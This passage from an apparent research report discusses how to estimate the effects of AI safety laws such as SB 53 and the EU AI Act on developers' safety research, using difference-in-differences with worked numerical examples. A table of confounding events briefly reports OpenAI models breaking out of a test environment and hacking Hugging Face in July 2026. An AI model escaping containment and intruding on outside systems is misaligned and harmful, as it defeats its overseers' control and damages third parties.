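Comparing each bound developer with its own past avoids comparing unlike companies, but it requires a forecast of what the developer would have done without the mandate. Finke, in *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, used a language model to classify publications by their titles. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The fall may be partly an error, because the count missed posts on Anthropic's alignment site. Still, if the three bound developers were moving in different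 directions, extending their past trends is an unreliable way to predict their safety shares in 2026.

For SB 53, developers just under the compute threshold seem the best main comparison, with universities as a check. Two imperfect comparison groups can also give a range for the law's effect. Suppose safety output rises by 12 papers at bound developers, 7 at universities and 1 at downstream firms. If output at bound developers would have risen more than at downstream firms but less than at universities without the law, the law added between 5 and 11 papers.

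### Laws that follow existing practice

The California Legislature wrote in the opening findings of *SB 53* (2025) that major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of the law codifies practices that major companies already claimed to follow, and Anthropic made the same point when it endorsed the bill. An analysis for the California State Assembly listed Anthropic as a supporter, two trade groups as opponents, and three more as opposed to the bill unless lawmakers amended it.

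A law like this may have a small effect on the developers it binds. If seven of ten bound developers already do everything it requires and the other three each add 10 papers, the average effect is 3 papers per developer. That would be a correct estimate for those ten, but a poor guide to the law's effect on developers that don't already follow these practices.

Legislatures tend to codify a practice while it is spreading, so the bound developers may have been increasing their testing already. If that increase simply continues after January 2026, it will inflate the study's estimate of SB 53's effect.

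The comparison could also miss a real effect. The law might have stopped developers from abandoning their voluntary commitments under competitive pressure. SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework could do this, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Bound developers' safety work could then stay flat even though the law had an effect, and difference-in-differences would detect that effect only if comparable unbound developers cut back.

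One way to separate these possibilities is to look at duties that were new to most developers. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. A rise in published research on those risks, with no similar rise on subjects that developers already covered well, would be better evidence than a general increase in safety papers.

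### Developers that arrange to stay outside

Developers can also influence which group they are in. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) listed ways to follow the letter of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose. A developer could train a small model to imitate a large one, spread training across many devices so that its computing power is hard to measure, or describe commercial work as scientific research. It could also keep a system outside the EU and send only indirect results to European users. These were mostly hypotheses, and Yew and colleagues reported little documentation of such behaviour in response to the Act.

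A company can't easily avoid SB 53's revenue test by splitting up, because the test counts affiliates' revenue. Training small models on a large model's output may work better as a way to avoid coverage under the state laws than under the EU's, because they treat synthetic data differently.

Avoidance biases the estimate if the developers that avoid the law differ from those that accept it. Suppose a law has no effect on research and would bind ten developers if none avoided it. Eight of them were going to add 5 safety papers each and two were going to add none, for an average of 4. The thirty smaller developers also add 4 each, so the correct estimate is zero. If the two that were going to add none keep their models below the threshold, the eight bound developers average 5 extra papers and the 32 unbound ones average 3.75, which produces a false effect of 1.25 papers.

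Researchers can correct this by classifying developers according to the models they had before lawmakers proposed the threshold, whatever they did later. In the example, this restores the original groups and the estimate of zero. This approach measures the effect of being targeted by the law. If many targeted developers avoid being bound, that effect will be smaller than the effect of being bound.

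Researchers could also check whether unusually many models fall just below the threshold of 10^26 operations, which might indicate that developers are avoiding it. But a single model below the threshold doesn't prove avoidance. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below it, yet the company recommended a lower threshold.

### Other events that hit the largest developers

Several recent events mainly affected the companies that the mandates bind, so the period effect in the regression can't remove their influence.

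| Date | Event | How it could distort a study |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Competition changed what large companies research and publish, while universities faced less pressure |
| November 2023 | The UK and US governments announced AI safety institutes | The institutes test leading developers' models, so evaluations could rise without a legal duty |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability | Research on cyber risks could rise three months after SB 53 took effect |
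| 12 June 2026 | The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July | Anthropic could test more, or publish less, because of federal pressure |
| July 2026 | OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face | Research on containing models could rise just as EU enforcement began |

The effect of the Hugging Face intrusion is the hardest to separate from that of a mandate. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the intrusion came to light in the week before 28 July, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. If OpenAI published more research on containment that winter, we could not tell from the dates alone whether it was responding to the intrusion or to the threat of fines.

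A study can leave out the developer that an event affected most and check whether the estimate holds. Here that would discard much of the data, because Anthropic and OpenAI produced 13 of the 23 safety publications that the AI Safety Index counted in early 2026 at the five companies SB 53 binds or probably binds. Leaving out topics may work better. If the estimated effect of SB 53 disappears without papers on cyber risk and containment, the events of 2026 are a more likely cause than the law.

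### Checking trends before the law

The usual check on a comparison group is a pre-trend test of whether the gap between bound and unbound developers was already changing before the law. Roth (2022), in *Pre-test with Caution*, found 70 papers in three leading economics journals that used event-study plots. Roth ran simulations based on the 12 with suitable data, and none of those 12 papers discussed how large a trend its data could rule out.

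In the most extreme simulation, a trend that the test would detect half the time produced a bias larger than the study's estimated effect. A 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

Passing the test can even increase the bias. Suppose a law has no effect, but the gap between bound and unbound developers widens by 4 papers every year. A researcher has data for two years before the law and one after, and each yearly change in the gap has a standard error of 3 papers. The change before the law is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds about 5.9 papers, so the test detects the widening only 27% of the time. When the test does not detect it, the researcher reports a false effect that averages 4.7 papers, which is more than the 4 papers by which the gap actually widens each year.

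The extra 0.7 arises because both changes depend on the gap in the last year before the law. If that gap is small by chance, the earlier widening looks small and the study passes the test. The later widening then looks larger than it is because it is measured from a low point. Roth found that selecting studies that pass the test made the bias worse in most of the 12 studies.

The problem is more severe when there are few developers. In simulations with 1,000 units, *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) found that a pre-trend test detected a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period 63% of the time. A study of AI developers might have thirteen units, which would make the same drift harder to detect.

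More years of data from before the law usually help, because a difference in trends has more time to appear, according to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog. But Roth warns that distant years are uninformative if recent events determine who a policy covers. Data from 2019, for example, are little help in predicting how companies would have behaved without the law in the commercial race that followed ChatGPT.

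Another option is to reverse the burden of proof. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) proposes tests that a study passes only if its data show that any difference in earlier trends was negligible. This is more honest, but a small study will usually fail. With a standard error of 3 papers, the simplest version of the test could not show that the yearly drift was below 4.9 papers, even if the measured drift was zero.

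### Placebo outcomes and dates

A placebo outcome is one that the law should not affect but a rival cause, such as general growth, would. The number of papers on robotics or protein structure is a reasonable choice. If it also rises faster at bound developers after SB 53, general growth probably explains some of the rise in safety papers. The subject should not draw on the same staff as safety research, because the law could then reduce the number of papers on it.

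A placebo date is a false start date for the law, tested on data from before the real one. In the AI Safety Index data, SB 53 had an apparent effect of about 3.1 publications per company a year. A simple test on the same data gives an effect of 3.4 − 0.25 = 3.15 for a placebo date of January 2024, and −0.25 for January 2025. A change as large as the apparent effect of SB 53 had therefore happened two years earlier for other reasons.

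### How large a departure would erase the estimate

Parallel trends is almost never exactly true, so the useful question is how wrong it can be before the conclusion fails. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, provide a way to answer it. Let $\delta_t$ be how much the gap would have changed without the law between the last year before it (year 0) and year $t$. The event-study estimate $\beta_t$ mixes this with the true effect $\tau_t$:

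$$\beta_t = \tau_t + \delta_t.$$

Ordinary difference-in-differences assumes that $\delta_t$ is zero after the law. Rambachan and Roth instead limit each yearly change after the law to a multiple $\bar M$ of the largest yearly change before it:

$$|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t| \le \bar M \times \max_{s<0} |\delta_{s+1} - \delta_s| \quad \text{for } t \ge 0.$$

Suppose bound developers led unbound ones by 5, 6, 8 and 10 papers in the four years before a law, then by 18 and 20 in the two years after. Measured from the last year before the law, the estimated effects are 8 and 10 papers. The largest yearly change in the gap before the law was 2 papers. If yearly drift after the law is at most $\bar M$ times that, the gap could have drifted by up to $2\bar M$ papers in the first year and $4\bar M$ by the second, even without the law.

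| Allowed departure, $\bar M$ | Effect in first year | Effect in second year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (parallel trends) | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 to 10 | 6 to 14 |
| 2 | 4 to 12 | 2 to 18 |
| 2.5 | 3 to 13 | 0 to 20 |
| 4 | 0 to 16 | −6 to 26 |

The breakdown value of $\bar M$ for the first-year estimate is 4, meaning that other causes would have to widen the gap by 8 papers in one year, four times the largest earlier change, to account for all of it. The second-year estimate is larger, but its breakdown value is only 2.5 because other causes can widen the gap in both years. This is a problem for studying safety research, which may take years to respond to a law.

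These ranges ignore statistical noise. If the first-year estimate has a standard error of 3 papers, its ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.1 to 13.9. A departure of about 2.1 papers is then enough to make the interval include zero, so the breakdown value falls from 4 to about 1. Rambachan and Roth's full method also accounts for noise in the earlier gaps, which would usually widen the range further.

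In this example the gap was already widening steadily, so it may be more sensible to assume that it would have kept widening at about the same pace. Extending the last yearly change of 2 papers reduces the first-year effect from 8 to 6. If the yearly change could have been up to $M$ papers larger or smaller, the effect is between $6 - M$ and $6 + M$. This range includes zero if the yearly change could have jumped from 2 papers to 8 without the mandate.

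Knowledge of other events can narrow the range. A researcher who is confident that the shocks of 2026 raised safety research at bound developers can rule out a downward bias. With $\bar M = 1$, the first-year range then shrinks from 6–10 papers to 6–8.

The AI Safety Index data do poorly on this test. The apparent effect of SB 53 is no larger than the change in the gap in 2024, so the breakdown value is about 1 even before counting noise. Another change like the one in 2024 would account for the whole estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says it was too early to assess in detail how SB 53 and the EU's rules would affect the way companies handle risk.

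Rambachan and Roth suggest $\bar M = 1$ as a natural benchmark when a study covers similar numbers of years before and after the policy. For AI mandates, the right value depends on which pre-policy years the study includes. If those years include the upheaval after ChatGPT's release, $\bar M = 1$ already allows for a large shock. If they cover only a calm period, a researcher should probably require the result to hold at $\bar M = 2$ or more, given how much happened in 2026.

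The estimated effect of Medicaid expansion on insurance coverage is more robust than its estimated effect on deaths, described earlier. In an example included with *HonestDiD*, the software that implements these methods, the estimated 2014 increase in the share of low-income adults without children who had health insurance stays statistically significant until $\bar M$ is about 2. The estimated effect on deaths is not significant at $\bar M = 1$. Medicaid provides insurance directly, while any effect on deaths has to come through better care. Similarly, an AI mandate's effect on required documents will probably be easier to establish than its effect on research.

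## Dating the effect when developers act before a law applies

Difference-in-differences assumes that a law has no effect in the last period before it applies. But developers can read draft bills, and they have some reasons to respond before the start date and others to wait until after it.

### Why developers act early, or wait

Malani and Reif (2015) argue in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation* that people plausibly respond to a law in advance when they look ahead, can find out what is coming, and gain by acting early. They studied American doctors, who care about a state's future liability rules as well as its current ones because moving between states is costly.

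Large AI developers meet all three conditions. A company that needs a team to test models for biological risks by January has to start recruiting months earlier, and a research project may take a year or more to publish. Companies may also hope to influence the law. A developer that publishes a safety framework while legislators are still drafting can argue that the law should require what the company already does, or that no law is needed. Regulators sometimes ask companies to act early. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page describes the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme that invites companies to comply with the Act's key obligations.

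On the other hand, a bill can change, be delayed or fail, and money spent on complying with a draft may be wasted. A developer may even postpone work it would otherwise have done, such as an evaluation that would count towards compliance if done later. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (Fenaroli, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which older Americans may have put off buying prescription drugs until Medicare began to cover them.

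### The size and direction of the bias

Suppose again that bound developers in the invented example wrote 3 of their 20 early papers because they expected the law. Without the law, they would have published 17 papers before the start date and 17 + 4 = 21 after it, so the true effect is 32 − 21 = 11 papers, not the estimated 8.

Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, derive the general rule. If $\varphi$ is the effect that expecting the law had in the period before it, then

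$$\text{estimate} = \text{true effect} - \varphi, \qquad 8 = 11 - 3.$$

The sign of $\varphi$ determines the direction of the bias. If bound developers had instead held back 3 papers until the law began, they would have published 23 without the law. The true effect would then be 5, so the estimate of 8 would be too high.

Piccininni and colleagues also separate the decision to adopt a policy from its implementation. The 11 papers are the effect of the decision and everything that followed from it. They can be attributed to implementation only if the decision changes later output through implementation alone. That may not hold for AI developers, because a researcher hired when a governor signed a bill might keep publishing even if a court blocked the law the day before it was due to apply.

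The early papers are also part of the law's effect. In the example, the law produced 3 papers per developer in the year before its start date and 11 in the year after, for a total of 14.

### What developers could expect, and when

| Date | Event | Likely effect on expectations |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act, with no specific rules for general-purpose models | Small for model developers |
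| December 2022 and June 2023 | EU governments, then the European Parliament, add such rules to their versions | EU duties on models become likely |
| July 2023 | Seven American companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House | Unclear |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators reach political agreement, including the 10^25 threshold | EU duties become nearly certain |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise in Seoul to publish safety frameworks | Unclear |
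| August 2024 | AI Act enters into force; California's legislature passes SB 1047 | Up |
| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Down in California |
| July 2025 | US Senate drops a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Up for state laws |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Californian duties become nearly certain |
| November and December 2025 | President Trump calls for a single federal standard and issues an executive order | Down for state laws |
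| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Up |
| 2026 | EU delays its rules for high-risk uses of AI | Slightly down |
| June to September 2026 | Members of Congress draft bills that would override state laws | Mixed |

For safety research, the AI Act's announcement period probably began no earlier than December 2022, because the original proposal concerned uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. Developers learned in December 2023 roughly which models the strictest rules would cover, twenty months before those rules applied.

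Safety publications at the largest companies jumped in 2024, the first year after the political agreement on the AI Act. Some of that increase could be anticipation of the Act, but general growth in safety research seems the better explanation for most of it. Safety research at the leading conferences also grew steeply that year, and most of it came from organisations that the Act would never bind. Mistral AI, which had good reason to expect EU duties, still published no safety research.

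SB 53 was signed only three months before it took effect, but developers may have started anticipating it much earlier, because the same senator, Scott Wiener, had introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. All of 2026 falls between the start dates of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and both laws apply to the same developers. A rise in safety research that year could therefore be a response to SB 53 or an early response to the RAISE Act.

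The EU delayed its high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest. The delay did not change the duties on general-purpose models, so it should have had little direct effect on frontier research. But developers have now seen that dates written into EU law can change, which may make them slower to prepare next time.

### Laws that might not last

Congress has been considering whether to override state AI laws for most of SB 53's existence. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against an override in July 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That vote might have convinced developers that state laws were safe, but Trump revived the proposal to override them four months later. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that overriding state laws will still take bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches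 of the federal government involved.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years. According to a document from Trahan's office, it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new standards.

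The part on frontier models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced it on 23 July, and the bill went to two House committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no later action. Senators were also negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the Senate bill would override state laws, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block some releases. By mid-September the senators had not published the text.

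Doubts about whether a law will last can weaken its effect even while it applies. Malani and Reif divide the effect after the start date into what people would do if the law lasted only one period and what they add because they expect it to continue. Suppose the first part is 8 papers a year and the second is 3. A law that everyone expects to be permanent then adds 11 papers a year. If developers see a 50% chance that Congress will override it after the first year, it adds only 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 9.5 papers in that year. An estimate of SB 53's effect in 2026 would therefore understate the effect that a law could have if developers expected it to last.

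The size of the understatement depends on what developers thought would replace SB 53. The 2025 moratorium came with no federal safety duties, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. A developer who expected the FRONTIER Act to replace SB 53 had little reason to stop preparing. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the Trump administration had mainly tried to preempt state safety laws until Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, after which officials took the risks more seriously. If so, developers had the most reason during SB 53's first few months to hope for repeal without a federal replacement.

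If Congress overrides the state laws, researchers could test whether safety research falls at the developers those laws bound. A fall would be evidence that the laws had increased it. If research did not fall, the laws may still have had an effect, because teams and testing methods can outlast the duty that created them and the FRONTIER Act would impose similar duties. The Callaway and Sant'Anna estimator would also need changes, since it assumes that once a law binds a developer, it continues to do so.

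### Were the voluntary commitments anticipation?

Most of the companies that made commitments in 2023 and 2024 were later bound by mandates, and the commitments covered much of what the mandates required. If the commitments were an early response to the coming laws, a study should count the resulting work as an effect of those laws. If they had a separate cause, such as public alarm after ChatGPT or pressure from the White House, the work belongs in the baseline.

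The estimated effect of a law can depend heavily on why developers acted early. Suppose eight of the ten developers bound by a law had a safety framework by the end of 2025, all ten had one in 2026, and no unbound developer ever wrote one. If the eight early frameworks had a separate cause, the law added 0.2 frameworks per bound developer. If developers wrote all eight because they expected the law, the law added 1.0.

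The White House commitments more plausibly had a separate cause. In July 2023, the EU had not settled its rules for general-purpose models, and Wiener would not introduce SB 1047 for another seven months. Companies surely expected some kind of regulation, but that expectation was too vague to count as anticipation of SB 53 and would probably have existed without it.

The Seoul commitments are harder to classify, because by May 2024 the AI Act was almost law and SB 1047 was moving through California's legislature. Comparing the signatories offers a partial test, since some, such as Naver and Cohere, had less reason than OpenAI or Google to expect duties under a Californian law. If the likely targets of SB 1047 kept their promises sooner and more fully than other signatories of similar size, anticipation would explain part of the difference. But the likely targets were the largest companies,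 so signatories of similar size are hard to find. A cautious study would report both extremes, 0.2 and 1.0 in the example.

### Anticipation or diverging trends?

Suppose the gap between bound and unbound developers grows by 3 papers in the last year before a law, after several years of no change. Bound developers may have been preparing for the law. Or they may have been growing faster for other reasons, in which case parallel trends has failed. Fenaroli shows that data from before the law can't distinguish the two. Writing $\delta$ for the amount by which the gap would have widened in the first year after the law anyway,

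$$\text{true effect} = \text{estimate} + \varphi - \delta.$$

With an estimate of 8, the same early rise is consistent with very different effects:

| Explanation of the 3-paper rise | Calculation | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | 8 + 3 − 0 | 11 |
| A separate trend that stopped when the law began | 8 + 0 − 0 | 8 |
| A separate trend that continued at the same pace | 8 + 0 − 3 | 5 |

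A flat gap before the law applies does not rule out anticipation either. Sant’Anna (2025), in *Causal Inference using Difference-in-Differences*, warns that researchers can test for anticipation only by assuming parallel trends, and vice versa, and that if both assumptions fail, "things can look good but be very bad". If bound developers wrote 3 extra safety papers in anticipation while competition cut their safety output by 3 relative to unbound developers, the gap would not change. If competition cut it by another 3 the next year, an estimated effect of 8 would mean a true effect of 8 + 3 + 3 = 14. The gap also stays flat if unbound developers expected the law to cover them and prepared just as much.

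The number of doctors rose before states capped punitive damages, which are payments meant to punish a defendant. Malani and Reif had to use historical evidence to argue that doctors were anticipating the caps, rather than responding to something that also led states to pass them, such as a friendly business climate. The caps applied to every industry, and well-publicised cases outside medicine had prompted them, including a $2.7 million award to a woman who spilled hot McDonald's coffee on herself. A friendly business climate should also have kept attracting doctors after the caps, but the rise stopped. To show that doctors could have seen the reform coming, Malani and Reif found 84 articles mentioning tort reform in Pennsylvania's two largest newspapers in the four years before the state's January 1997 cap.

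For AI developers, the most useful evidence would be timing. Anticipation should strengthen after news that makes a law more likely and weaken after a veto or delay, while a general trend should not follow the legislative calendar. Job advertisements respond faster than papers, so they are the better outcome for this test. A rise confined to work on risks named in the bill also suggests anticipation more than a rise across all safety topics does. Internal plans that cite the bill would be the strongest evidence, though outsiders seldom see them.

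When the evidence is incomplete, Fenaroli's method gives a range. In the example, suppose anticipation could explain anything from none to all of the 3-paper rise, and the trend after the law was no larger than the trend before it. The effect is then between 5 and 11 papers. If job advertisements show that anticipation explains at least 2 of the 3 papers, the range narrows to between 9 and 11.

Fenaroli also uses the period between a law's announcement and its start to judge how much anticipation is plausible. Medicare's drug coverage suits this approach because it was announced two years before it started. New York City's school funding reform doesn't, because it followed long litigation and nobody can say when schools began to expect it. Most AI laws look more like the New York case.

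### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to move the baseline back to a period before anyone expected the law. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) calls this "backing up" the analysis. Suppose a law applies from 2026, when the gap between bound and unbound developers is 18 papers:

| Baseline year | Years of anticipation allowed | Gap in that year | Estimated effect |
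|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 2024 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 2023 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| 2022 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

The estimate stops changing once the baseline is early enough, which suggests that developers began acting in anticipation of the law in 2024. If the estimate had kept rising as the baseline moved earlier, a long-running difference in trends would have been the more likely explanation.

With an earlier baseline, parallel trends must hold for longer. If the gap would have widened by 1 paper a year without the law, moving the baseline from 2025 to 2023 removes the 3 papers of bias but adds 2 papers of false effect. In the AI Safety Index data, SB 53's apparent effect is about 3.1 publications per company a year with 2025 as the baseline, 2.9 with 2024, and 6.0 with 2023, the last year before either Californian bill. Taking 6.0 as the effect means attributing all the extra growth at these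 companies since 2023 to SB 53, which is hardly credible.

A second remedy is to exclude the announcement window, meaning the months between a law's announcement and its start date. This suits a study with monthly data on SB 53, which would lose only October to December 2025. A study of the AI Act would lose everything from December 2023 to July 2025. A researcher who excluded the window for every law would have almost no recent data left, because at all times since December 2023 at least one AI law or enforcement power has been announced but not yet in effect. Excluding the window also leaves the early response unmeasured.

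Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator allows for a fixed number of anticipation periods, $k$. It measures each group's change from period $g - k - 1$ instead of $g - 1$, where $g$ is the period in which the law first binds the group. It also excludes controls that the law will bind within the next $k$ periods, because they may be preparing too. With $k = 1$ and yearly data, a developer that will cross the EU's compute threshold next year can't serve as a control this year. This removes some of the most comparable developers from a small pool of controls. The researcher also has to know $k$, and the right value could differ between a company with a lobbying office in Brussels and one without.

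Malani and Reif's remedy is to model expectations directly. In one of their models, a law has an immediate effect $\gamma$, and each further year in which people expect it to apply adds an effect that shrinks by a factor $\theta$ with distance. For a permanent law that everyone foresees,

$$\text{effect after the start} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\theta}, \qquad \text{effect } k \text{ years before} = \frac{\gamma\,\theta^k}{1-\theta}.$$

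With $\gamma = 8$ and $\theta = 3/11$, the law adds 11 papers in each year after it starts, 3 in the year before it starts, and about 0.8 in the year before that. Ordinary difference-in-differences, using the year before the law as its baseline, would recover only 8 of those 11 papers a year.

In Malani and Reif's preferred analysis of damage caps, the estimated increase in the number of doctors was 1.1% when they ignored expectations and between 1.5% and 2.6% when they accounted for them. These results are fragile, because the estimates fell close to zero when they used past instead of future numbers of doctors to account for expectations. Other modeling choices mattered more than anticipation did. For example, the estimate that ignored expectations was 7.1% without a separate trend for each state.

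This approach needs more data than a study of AI developers is likely to have. Malani and Reif had two decades of figures by state and medical specialty, and their estimates were still no longer statistically significant when they used less than three years on each side of the reform. A study of thirteen developers would do better to report the estimate for several baselines, explain which one the legislative record supports, and use Fenaroli's ranges to show how much anticipation could change the estimate.

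### SB 1047 as a test of expectation without obligation

Piccininni and colleagues note that governments sometimes announce a policy and never implement it. SB 1047 nearly fits that description. It would have applied to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. They would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down completely and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor. The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Because it never bound anyone, any response to it must have come from the expectation that it might become law.

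A study could compare the likely targets of California's SB 1047 with other developers before the bill was introduced in February 2024, while it was pending, and after it was vetoed that September. If safety work at the targets rose relative to other developers while the bill was pending, then fell after the veto, this would suggest that expecting a law is enough to change developers' behaviour. The bill was pending for only about eight months, which is too short for a change to show up in research papers, so the study would have to measure job advertisements, evaluations or the wording of safety frameworks.

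Any response to the bill may understate the effect of a law that was certain to pass, because developers were never sure that Newsom would sign. If the targeted developers gave the bill a 40% chance and each advertised 2 extra safety jobs, they might have advertised 5 each had they been sure it would become law. This assumes that the response is proportional to the probability, but a company might instead wait until a law is more likely than not and then hire a whole team.

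Other events in the same months are a bigger problem. The Seoul commitments came in May 2024 and the AI Act entered into force in August, and both affected many of the same companies. The best solution is to look for a practice that only SB 1047 would have required. If the developers it was likely to cover began publishing plans for a complete shutdown in the summer of 2024 and stopped after the veto, neither the AI Act nor the Seoul commitments would easily explain it. Finding no such pattern would be weaker evidence, because developers still had reason to expect a Californian law after the veto. Newsom said in his veto message that the state still needed to act, and SB 53 followed a year later.

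The veto may also help researchers choose a baseline for SB 53. Between October 2024 and June 2025, developers had less reason than before to prepare for duties under California law, and for part of that time Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws. They were still preparing for the AI Act, but so were the developers in the comparison group, whose models were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Those nine months are probably the best baseline for outcomes that respond within weeks. Papers published during that period may still reflect projects that developers began while SB 1047 was pending.

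## Handling spillovers to developers the law does not bind

A spillover, meaning an effect of the law on developers it does not bind, distorts a difference-in-differences estimate. When a law binds foreign companies directly, its effect on them is not a spillover. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes EU laws that apply outside the EU from imitation of those laws by other legislatures. In both cases the foreign developer has a legal duty, so the researcher only has to classify the developer correctly.

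### How a mandate reaches unbound developers

A company that must meet strict rules in one large market may find it cheaper to build one product for the whole world than to maintain two versions. This is one form of what the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the "Brussels effect". Often it changes only what a bound developer sells elsewhere, but it spills over to other developers when an unbound company builds on the product and inherits its safeguards. Selling one product worldwide would also ruin a study comparing a company's European products with its American ones, because both would have changed.

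Developers the law does not bind can also copy what bound developers publish. A smaller company could adapt a safety framework published under SB 53 with little effort. But the availability of published frameworks may not be enough to make other developers adopt them. Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, and two years later a table by the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

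Common standards and shared advisers are another route for spillovers. SaferAI advises both governments and companies, and its founder, Campos (2025), says in *The EU Code of Practice* that it helped write the risk framework of the Emirati company G42. Campos also says that the EU's Code largely improved on a framework SaferAI had published. An adviser who learns from the Code can take its methods to clients the law does not bind.

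Customers may also spread the requirements. A bank that gets used to the documentation the AI Act requires from one AI supplier may demand the same from all its other suppliers of AI.

Researchers who change jobs can raise or lower safety output at unbound developers. A safety researcher who moves from a bound developer to an unbound one brings the bound developer's methods along. But a bound developer may also hire people from an unbound one to carry out its framework, which reduces the unbound developer's safety research.

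### Why the estimate can be too low or too high

In the invented example, safety output rose by 12 papers at each bound developer and 4 at each unbound one, which gives an estimate of 8. Suppose 2 of those 4 papers came from copying frameworks that the law made public. Without the law, each unbound developer would have added only 2 papers, and the parallel-trends assumption implies the same for each bound developer. The true effect is therefore 12 − 2 = 10, so the estimate is 2 papers too low.

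Now suppose that nobody copied anything, but bound developers hired safety staff away from unbound developers, so each unbound developer added 4 papers instead of 5. The true effect is 12 − 5 = 7, but the estimate is 12 − 4 = 8, which is too high.

Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, derived the general rule for policies whose effects cross geographic borders. If $\tau$ is the average effect on bound developers and $s$ is the average spillover on unbound ones, then

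$$\text{estimate} = \tau - s, \qquad 8 = 10 - 2 = 7 - (-1).$$

The four averages are the same in both cases, so they can't show which one is true.

The effect on bound developers also includes their influence on each other. Suppose 3 of the 10 papers in the copying case came from bound developers reading each other's frameworks. A law that bound only one developer would then have added 7 papers at that developer, which would have had no other bound developers to learn from.

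### The effect on the field

A policymaker usually wants to know how much safety research a law adds in total. With ten bound developers and thirty unbound ones, the same estimate of 8 papers is consistent with very different totals:

| What happened | Effect per bound developer | Spillover per unbound developer | Effect on the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 8 | 0 | 10 × 8 = 80 papers |
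| Copying | 10 | +2 | 10 × 10 + 30 × 2 = 160 papers |
| Hiring | 7 | −1 | 10 × 7 − 30 × 1 = 40 papers |

Even after correcting the bias, a researcher has to count the change at unbound developers to find the law's total effect. In the copying case, multiplying the true effect of 10 papers by the ten bound developers gives 100 papers, which omits the 60 that unbound developers added. In the hiring case, the same calculation gives 70 papers, but unbound developers produced 30 fewer, so the net gain is 40.

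Substituting $\tau = 8 + s$ gives a simple formula for this example:

$$\text{effect on the field} = 10\tau + 30s = 80 + 40s.$$

If hiring by bound developers had reduced each unbound developer's output by 2 papers a year, the law would have had no effect on the field's total. It would have moved 60 papers a year from unbound to bound developers, yet the difference-in-differences estimate would still be a gain of 8 papers per bound developer.

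Bound developers may also hire from universities outside the study. The estimate of the effect on bound developers stays correct, but the field gains less than the study's developers do because those universities lose the people hired.

### When a law binds only downstream companies

A spillover can even make a safety law reduce safety. In the theoretical model of Laufer and colleagues, the creator of a general-purpose AI system first brings safety to a level $x$. A specialist that adapts the system, for instance for medical screening, then brings the finished product to a level $y$. In a simple version, revenue equals $y$, the two split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds:

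$$\text{creator's profit} = \tfrac{1}{2}y - x^2, \qquad \text{specialist's profit} = \tfrac{1}{2}y - (y-x)^2.$$

Without a law, each company adds 0.25, the point at which a little more safety would cost as much as it earns. The product's safety is 0.50.

Suppose a law now requires the specialist to sell a product with safety of at least 0.49 but does not bind the creator. The creator can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must make up the difference or leave the market. By doing so, the creator gives up 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs.

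| | No law | Law binds the specialist | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the creator (unbound) | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Safety added by the specialist (bound) | 0.25 | 0.49 | +0.24 |
| Safety of the product | 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.01 |

A study that used the creator as the control would estimate an effect of 0.24 − (−0.25) = 0.49, which looks like a large improvement even though the product became slightly less safe. With the same formulas, a requirement of 0.38 also leads the creator to stop investing, but it cuts the product's safety by almost a quarter.

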